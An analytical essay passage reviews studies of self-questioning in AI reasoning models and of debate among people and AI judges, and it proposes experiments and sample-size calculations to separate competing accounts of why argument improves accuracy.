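Averaging two guesses helped more when people waited between them. It reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 per cent for guesses made at the same time and by about 30 per cent for guesses more than five weeks apart. People chose when to guess, so something other than the delay may explain part of the difference. Nobody asked them to argue against their first guess. A good objection might correct a habitual error that simply guessing again can't, but the Basel data are too ambiguous to show that it does.

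### Models that question themselves

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, usually because its developers trained it with rewards for correct answers. The reasoning often contains remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right". Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that such models do well because their reasoning resembles a conversation among people with different views.

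The researchers collected reasoning on 8,262 problems, including logic, mathematics and science, and compared two reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same foundations. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to detect four conversational behaviours. The figures below show how many percentage points more often each behaviour appeared repeatedly in the reasoning model's text than in the ordinary model's, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the text.

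| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | none reported | +29.3 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

On one chemistry problem, R1 generated an objection to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while V3 went straight to a wrong answer. R1 also showed behaviours like this more often on harder problems.

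All this evidence is correlational. R1 and V3 differ in much of their training, so comparing them can't show that conversational behaviours made R1 more accurate. Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the behaviours account for part of the reasoning models' advantage, but this kind of model relies on an assumed direction of causation, so it can't establish one.

The evidence that one model's text contains several distinct voices is weaker. Kim and colleagues had Gemini divide each text among imagined speakers and describe their personalities. To validate the method, they removed the names from 1,196 human debates and conversations, and Gemini's count of the speakers closely tracked the real number. This shows that Gemini can count speakers when a text has several, but it doesn't establish that a text by one model has more than one.

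### Turning up surprise

Kim and colleagues then altered the internal activity of a small model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many simpler patterns called *features*. From 32,768 features, they chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and added it to the activity as the model wrote.

The model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. All four conversational behaviours became more common when the feature was stronger.

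This result is causal, since the researchers changed the feature and kept the puzzles the same. Why the feature helped is less clear. The model also checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, and the test of accuracy didn't adjust for how much it wrote. In these puzzles, a solver who reaches 20 instead of 32 knows the attempt has failed without hearing another point of view. The feature may have helped simply by making the model keep checking and trying again.

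Kim and colleagues also tested randomly chosen features. Those linked to conversation raised accuracy only about four percentage points more than the others. Most of the large gain therefore comes from the surprise feature rather than from conversation in general.

### What reward for accuracy produced

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle. Nine tenths of the reward depended on a correct answer and one tenth on the required layout, so nothing rewarded conversation. Over 250 steps of training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and the model's output contained more questions to itself and more contradictions of its own statements. By step 120 the output referred to the model as "we" and included suggestions for new approaches after failures. Shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160, then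 declined as the model needed fewer attempts.

The run shows that training for accuracy can produce self-questioning. It doesn't show that self-questioning produced the accuracy, because both rose together.

Before the reward training, Kim and colleagues taught some models to imitate dialogues between invented characters and others to imitate one person's reasoning about the same problems, with the same correct answers. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model that had imitated dialogues answered about 38 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 28 per cent for the one that had imitated a single person's reasoning. For the small Llama models, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. A Qwen model that had imitated no examples eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

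The kind of example caused these differences, but the two kinds differed in more than the number of speakers. In the samples that Kim and colleagues print, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32, and recalculate, whereas the single reasoner goes directly to the solution. The models may have benefited from seeing mistakes corrected. Kim and colleagues didn't include a monologue with the same false starts, which would have tested this.

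### When doubt accompanies wrong answers

Two later studies give reason to doubt that more self-questioning means better reasoning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. For each of nine behaviours, they calculated how much more often answers were right when the behaviour was present than when it was absent. Self-correction, testing hypotheses and voicing uncertainty were much more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, but none of the three was among the best predictors of a right answer.

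Harder questions provoke more doubt and more wrong answers, so Nyandwi and colleagues also had a small reasoning model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared answers to the same problem. These are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Behaviour | All text-only models and questions | Same question, one reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 |
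| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing hypotheses | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Voicing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Self-correction does much better in the second column, where it comes close to the best predictor, which is whether confidence fitted the reasoning. That predictor is also suspect, because the model that labelled the behaviours had seen the correct answers. When it labelled confidence as fitting the reasoning, the answer was right 99.6 per cent of the time, so the label may do little more than record whether the answer was correct.

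The other study, *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, July 2026), compared right and wrong answers of similar length from a small reasoning model on competition mathematics. Among the shortest fifth of answers, wrong ones contained 14.6 repeated calculations per 100 words and right ones 4.9. The gap persisted in every length group except the longest. But phrases of doubt such as "wait" and "hold on" were about equally common in right and wrong answers. The comparison pooled easy and hard problems, so difficulty could explain some of the gap in repetition.

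### Why both findings can be true

A behaviour can improve accuracy and still be more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems without making a mistake and makes one on each of the other 40. If it never corrects itself, it scores 60 per cent. If it tries to correct all 40 mistakes and succeeds with half, it scores 80 per cent. But only half of the answers that contain a correction are right, compared with all of the others. Self-correction would therefore look harmful by Nyandwi and colleagues' measure, even though it raised the score by 20 percentage points.

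Their own results support this reading. Among answers with at least one detected fault, those with self-correction ended up right more often, by 39 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' interventions address what happens when a model questions itself more, while most of the evidence against them concerns which answers already contain questioning.

Nyandwi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told a small reasoning model to express doubt at every step. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 80.2 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and from 58.4 to 46.3 per cent on another, which conflicts with the claim that more doubt is always better. The result can still be consistent with the surprise experiment, because doubt expressed at every step, like an objection from an appointed devil's advocate, is no evidence that anything is wrong.

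Lee and colleagues tried to train a model to argue with itself usefully. Whenever the model reached a provisional answer, their method rewarded reasoning that had led to a right answer and penalised reasoning that had led away from one. Compared with a model trained the same way but without this step, it abandoned its approach 41 per cent less often and pointed out contradictions 13 per cent more often. Average accuracy rose from 58.1 to 59.5 per cent, although it fell on one of the four sets of problems.

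A reasoning model may also gain less from other debaters. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a small reasoning model changed its answer in only 2 to 6 per cent of cases, compared with 42 to 90 per cent for ordinary models of similar size.

### Habits learned from people

These results are hard to take as support for the general account, mainly because every model had already learned from human writing, which is full of questions, replies and second thoughts. Kim and colleagues' small model may have already learned human ways of reasoning from that writing, and the reward then reinforced the ones that worked.

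A model can learn to correct itself by imitating examples. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of the model OLMo-3 that had been trained only by imitation, before any reinforcement learning. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 1 per cent for the ordinary version.

The selection is still some evidence that self-questioning improved accuracy, since the reward was for accuracy and not for sounding thoughtful. The decline in shifts of perspective suggests that the model dropped them once they stopped helping. This fits the general account better than the preference version of the human-specific account, because the reward involved no audience to please. It doesn't rule out the cognitive version, because a model that had learned the human habit of defending its first idea could also benefit from learning the human remedy.

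In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of them Kim's co-authors, argue much more broadly that intelligence is inherently social. The experiments fit a more modest explanation equally well: a solver that can't see the whole solution in advance benefits from noticing its mistakes, and these models learned to do that from text in which people correct one another. Testing whether a reasoner would develop self-questioning without human argument would require a model that had never learned from it.

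## Tests that would separate the two accounts

Testing a model that had never learned from human argument would help to separate the general account from the human-specific one, but other tests could too. The table gives the two accounts' predictions for five of them. "Partly run" means an existing study includes some of the design but lacks a comparison the test needs. The tests without that label are proposals.

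| Test | General account | Cognitive version | Preference version | Independent-answers view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People and AI judges start equally accurate and read the same debates (partly run) | Both gain | People gain more | Neither gains, but people trust the verdict more | Neither gains, because the two assigned answers cancel out |
| 2. Bare answers or irrelevant text replace the arguments (partly run) | Arguments work best for people and machines | Arguments work best for people | Accuracy is the same, but people prefer arguments | Bare answers work as well as arguments |
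| 3. A model trains for accuracy alone and has never seen human dialogue (proposal) | A critic helps more than rechecking | A critic helps no more than rechecking | A critic adds nothing, as there is nobody to please | A vote among separate attempts works as well as a critic |
| 4. People have a say that can't affect the verdict (partly run) | Accuracy rises only if the judge hears them | Accuracy rises only if the judge hears them | Satisfaction and trust rise, but accuracy doesn't | Accuracy rises only if they add an independent answer |
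| 5. Debaters become more or less biased towards their own side (proposal) | Debate beats working alone even without bias | Debate's advantage grows with bias and vanishes without it | Debate has no advantage in accuracy | A vote does as well at every level of bias |

### Judges who start level

In an October 2026 study similar to test 1, Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate and gave AI judges no consistent benefit. The cognitive version predicts this result, but the difference in starting accuracy could also explain it. The people started at 41 per cent and several of the AI judges at about 85 per cent. Even a perfect debate could have added only about 15 points to those judges' scores, and they had about twice as many right answers to lose as the people did.

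It is fairer to ask how often each judge corrected a wrong answer and how often it gave up a right one. These figures follow from the study's results for judges without assigned beliefs:

| Judge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
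| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

GPT-5.2 did better than people on both counts, although its score rose by less than 6 points while theirs rose by 16. Claude gave up right answers at about the same rate as people, but it started with far more of them, so its score fell. The AI figures are based on few mistakes, and they include each debate twice because the judges read it in both orders.

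These rates don't settle the matter either, because a judge that is right 85 per cent of the time makes its mistakes on the questions it finds hardest, while the people hadn't heard of most of the subjects. Carro and colleagues tried to equalise the starting points by assigning beliefs to the AI judges, and the ranking changed. GPT-5.2 now gained one percentage point and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to hold the false general belief, reading the debate lowered its accuracy from 17 to 6 per cent. Among people who really held that belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent. This may be because people and machines respond differently to debate, or because holding a belief differs from following an instruction to hold one.

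A better version of test 1 would use discoveries announced after the AI judge's training ended, so that it didn't know the answers. People and AI judges would read the same debates, in both orders, and state their answer and confidence before and after. Choosing older questions because the AI got them wrong would bias the result. A judge that had guessed wrong would guess right some of the time on a second try, which would make the debate look more helpful than it was. To avoid this, the experimenters would need to pick the questions using one set of the judge's answers and collect new answers for the test.

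Equal gains in both groups would count against the cognitive version, though its defenders could reply that the AI judges had learned human habits from human writing. If only people gained, that would count against the general account, provided the AI judges could assess the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI as a legal decision tool, suggests that a model unable to evaluate two competing arguments will find them equally convincing. Such a judge would gain nothing from debate, for reasons largely unrelated to human psychology.

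General ability is a poor guide to how well a model judges arguments. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a comparison of human and AI ratings of debate speeches, two small Qwen models outperformed GPT-4o. It would be safer to test each judge beforehand on sound and faulty arguments about other subjects. The order of the arguments also affects accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, a small Llama model with no assigned belief was right 83 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42 per cent when it came second.

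Rahman and colleagues came closest to matching the debates by giving human and AI judges the same COVID-19 claims under the same procedures. After debates, people, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model were all right about 70 per cent of the time. AI judges without assigned personalities reached the same verdict as people in 67.9 per cent of cases. Unrelated mistakes would have produced agreement only about 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so people and AI judges tended to go wrong on the same claims. But equal final accuracy doesn't show that debate helped them equally, since the AI judges may have known more beforehand.

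### Taking out the reasons

In test 2, people or models answer a question and then revise their answers. The first group revises after reading other participants' answers and reasons, the second after reading only the answers, the third after reading reasons of the same length about an unrelated problem, and the fourth without reading anything. The gap between the first and second groups measures the value of the arguments, and the gap between the second and fourth measures the value of knowing what others think.

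Bertalanič and Fortuna ran every group except the one given bare answers. On mathematics problems, their Qwen models did worse after real debate than after either alternative. Without a bare-answers group, it is unclear whether the debaters followed wrong answers or believed wrong reasons. Debaters also read more, about 16,000 tokens per problem compared with about 11,000 for the models given unrelated reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna add that reasoning about a different problem might still teach a useful method. Scrambling the words would prevent that but might confuse the model.

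If bare answers worked as well as reasons, that would count against both the general account and the cognitive version, but only on questions where hearing the answer isn't enough to check it. The bat-and-ball puzzle is unsuitable because someone who hears the right price can check it without an argument. The footbridge calculation would work better, since someone told that it is faulty still doesn't know that the problem is in line 23.

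An even simpler test for a judged debate is to replace the critic's whole argument with the word "wrong". If the weaker judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments did just as well with that one word, they had been copying the critic. Reading the judges' written reasoning can't replace this test, because Elasky and colleagues found that when weaker judges appeared to check a claim, they were more often rationalising or inventing steps.

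### The argumentative theory in groups of models

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, used similar controls to test Mercier and Sperber's theory on AI. Four models of very different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions, then criticised one another's answers and revised their own four times. Their scores rose and moved closer together. When the models revised alone, their scores hardly changed, and when irrelevant remarks replaced the criticism, the smaller models got worse. When the models were told not to revise, three of them stayed level but one still improved.

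Pecher concludes that the theory's principles aren't confined to people, and that reasoning together may be better than reasoning alone for any kind of reasoner. That would support the general account. But real criticism usually reveals which answer the critic favours. The irrelevant remarks contained neither this information nor any reasons, so the smaller models may just have adopted the largest model's answers.

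Some of Pecher's own figures fit that explanation. On ten questions that Pecher checked by hand, the three smaller models together gave 21 more right answers across four rounds of debate than when they revised alone, while the largest gave seven fewer. In a later experiment, a small model's score rose from 51 to 78 per cent over three rounds with eight critics, most of them larger. A model from the same family, nearly seven times its size, rose only from 72 to 74 per cent. The small model may have been readier to take advice, since it is unlikely to have become the better reasoner in three rounds.

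Pecher also reports that valid criticism tended to precede right answers. Calculations from the published proportions show that models were right about 90 per cent of the time after valid criticism and 53 per cent after invalid criticism. But Pecher counted criticism as valid if it supported the right answer, whatever the quality of its reasoning. When a question is easy, critics will favour the right answer and models will give it.

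Pecher finds the best support for the argumentative theory in groups of four identical models, which didn't improve at any of three model sizes. But both accounts predict this result. The argumentative theory requires participants with different views, and under the independent-answers view, copies make the same mistakes. Pecher scored each model separately and didn't compare the debates with a vote, so the results can't favour either explanation.

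The experiments were also small, with at most 100 questions and three repetitions each. Pecher acknowledges this and ran no significance tests. With 100 questions, a score of 75 per cent is uncertain by about eight points either way. The dissertation is a useful pilot, and adding bare answers and a vote to its design would make it a proper run of test 2.

### Training without human argument

Kim and colleagues' small models developed self-questioning during training that didn't reward it, but they had already been trained on a great deal of human conversation. Test 3 would train two models from scratch. One would learn only from material generated by programs, such as worked arithmetic, records of running code and formal proofs. The other would learn from the same material plus human dialogue. Both would then train on puzzles, rewarded only for right answers.

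Researchers couldn't expect the model without dialogue to write "wait", so they would have to examine its behaviour. They could count how often it produced a result, tested it against the target and replaced it, then prevent it from doing this and measure any loss of accuracy. They should also give the model a critic, meaning a copy of itself trained to find errors, and compare this with using the same amount of computation for rechecking or for separate attempts followed by a vote. If the model didn't learn to criticise itself, that would prove little, because training might never produce the habit even if it were useful.

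If the model without dialogue did better with a critic than with rechecking, the cognitive version couldn't easily explain it, because the model would have no human habits for the critic to correct. If only the twin benefited from a critic, that would count against the general account. If a vote among separate attempts matched the critic, the independent-answers view would explain the benefit more simply.

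The hardest part would be keeping human argument out of the training data. People discuss alternatives in comments on computer code, and textbooks include answers to imagined objections. A model could even learn the pattern from the records of a program that tries a step, fails and goes back. A model trained on such narrow material might also be too weak to learn anything interesting. Supporters of each account would also have to agree in advance whether checking one's own sum counts as disagreement. Otherwise either side could explain away an unfavorable result, as Kahneman and Treisman did.

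### A say that comes too late

Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students thought a procedure was fairer if they could speak, even if they spoke only after the decision. The decision set a target for how much work to do, which has no correct value, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. Test 4 would repeat the experiment with a dispute that has a known answer, such as whether a supplier delivered forty boxes or fifty. Some people would state their case before the judge decided, some would state it after the judge had sealed the verdict, and the rest would say nothing. The experimenters would record whether the verdict was right, how satisfied each person was with the procedure, and how likely each person thought the verdict was to be right.

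Speaking after a verdict is sealed can't make the verdict more accurate. If people who spoke then still thought the verdict more likely to be right, their liking for the procedure would have affected their judgement of its accuracy, as the preference version predicts. If verdicts became more accurate when the judge heard both parties, the preference version couldn't be the whole explanation. The test can't separate the general account from the cognitive version, because both make the same prediction here.

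People might take an invitation to speak as a sign that the organisers were careful, which would be a sensible reason to trust the verdict more. The experimenters could remove that reason by publicly drawing lots for the chance to speak. They would also need to analyse those who won and lost the verdict separately, since people have another reason to approve of a verdict that favours them.

For AI debates, the test needs a second version, with users in place of the parties. All of them would see the same AI answer, and half would be told, truthfully, that two AI systems had debated it after it was final. Any extra trust in that half would have nothing to do with the answer's quality. Carro and colleagues saw something similar when participants discussed a debate in a chat room. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100, although accuracy hardly changed. But those participants could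 still change their answers, and test 4 requires a discussion that can't change the answer.

### More and less bias

*Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) explains that, on the argumentative theory, bias does no harm as long as others challenge it. If debate works by supplying scrutiny that biased reasoners lack, it should help most when bias is strong and not at all when there is none. On the general account, debate should help somewhat even without bias.

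Test 5 would therefore compare debate with working alone for the same length of time, at several levels of bias. These invented scores show results that would fit each account:

| Bias | Working alone | Debate, if the cognitive version is right | Debate, if the general account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| Strong | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Debate adds ten points under strong bias in both cases, so only the row without bias separates the accounts. An experiment that used only ordinary people, or models with ordinary human habits, would not show the difference. The comparison would also have to include a vote among people or models working alone, since on the independent-answers view it should do as well as debate.

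Experimenters could make people more biased by paying them to win, and less biased by paying them for the right answer. With models, they would have to change the training reward, since instructions made no lasting difference to the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study. To confirm that the bias had changed, they could show each debater the same argument twice, once as its own and once as a stranger's, and compare the debater's ratings. This check would be harder with people, who might recognise their own words.

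Changing a model's beliefs by altering its internal activity can damage its knowledge. Carro and colleagues used this method to try to give some copies of a small Gemma model true general beliefs. Before any debate, those copies were right between 59 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the unaltered model. A change in bias could do similar damage, so the design needs a score for the model working alone at every level of bias.

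Bias can also make people worse listeners. In a group discussion, where everyone both argues and listens, stronger bias would make members more stubborn as well as more one-sided. A separate judge, whose bias stayed the same, would keep the two effects apart. Testing several levels of bias also matters because, according to Carro and colleagues, a 2023 study by Edoardo Baccini and others found that whether this bias helps or hinders a group depends on its strength.

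### How many judgments the tests need

Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time without debate and 75 per cent of the time with it. An experiment should have a good chance of detecting this, conventionally 80 per cent, and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If different judges take part in each condition, the number of judgments needed in each is approximately

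$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent target. With $p_1 = 0.70$ and $p_2 = 0.75$, the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.3975 / 0.0025$, or about 1,250 judgments per condition.

Rahman and colleagues had 448 debates, enough to detect a rise from 70 to about 78 per cent in this kind of comparison. Carro and colleagues' 92 debate readers were enough to detect only a rise to about 87 per cent. Both studies asked the same people before and after, which takes fewer people to detect the same gain. With that design, if a quarter of judges change their answers, as in Carro and colleagues' main experiment, detecting a five-point gain takes about 780 people. Bertalanič and Fortuna's 1,017 problems are in the right range, but they used that many with only one model and one kind of problem.

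Test 1 needs even more judgments, because it compares two gains. Suppose debate raises people's accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent and leaves AI judges at 70. If each of the four conditions has separate judges, detecting the difference between those gains takes nearly 2,600 judgments per condition, so people would have to make more than 5,000 in total. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, spread over ten groups, to test whether the effect of a procedure depended on people's earlier beliefs. That was enough to detect what statisticians call a medium-sized effect, but not a difference of five points.

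Several judgments by one person also provide less information than the same number by different people. Rahman and colleagues' participants judged 8.8 debates each on average. If the correlation between one person's judgments were only 0.05, the experiment would need 39 per cent more judgments, or about 1,740 instead of 1,250. AI judgments are cheap, but having an AI judge read the same hundred debates fifty times doesn't increase the number of debates tested. A convincing version of test 1 would need many hundreds of different questions, each with a known answer that neither the people nor the AI judges had come across.
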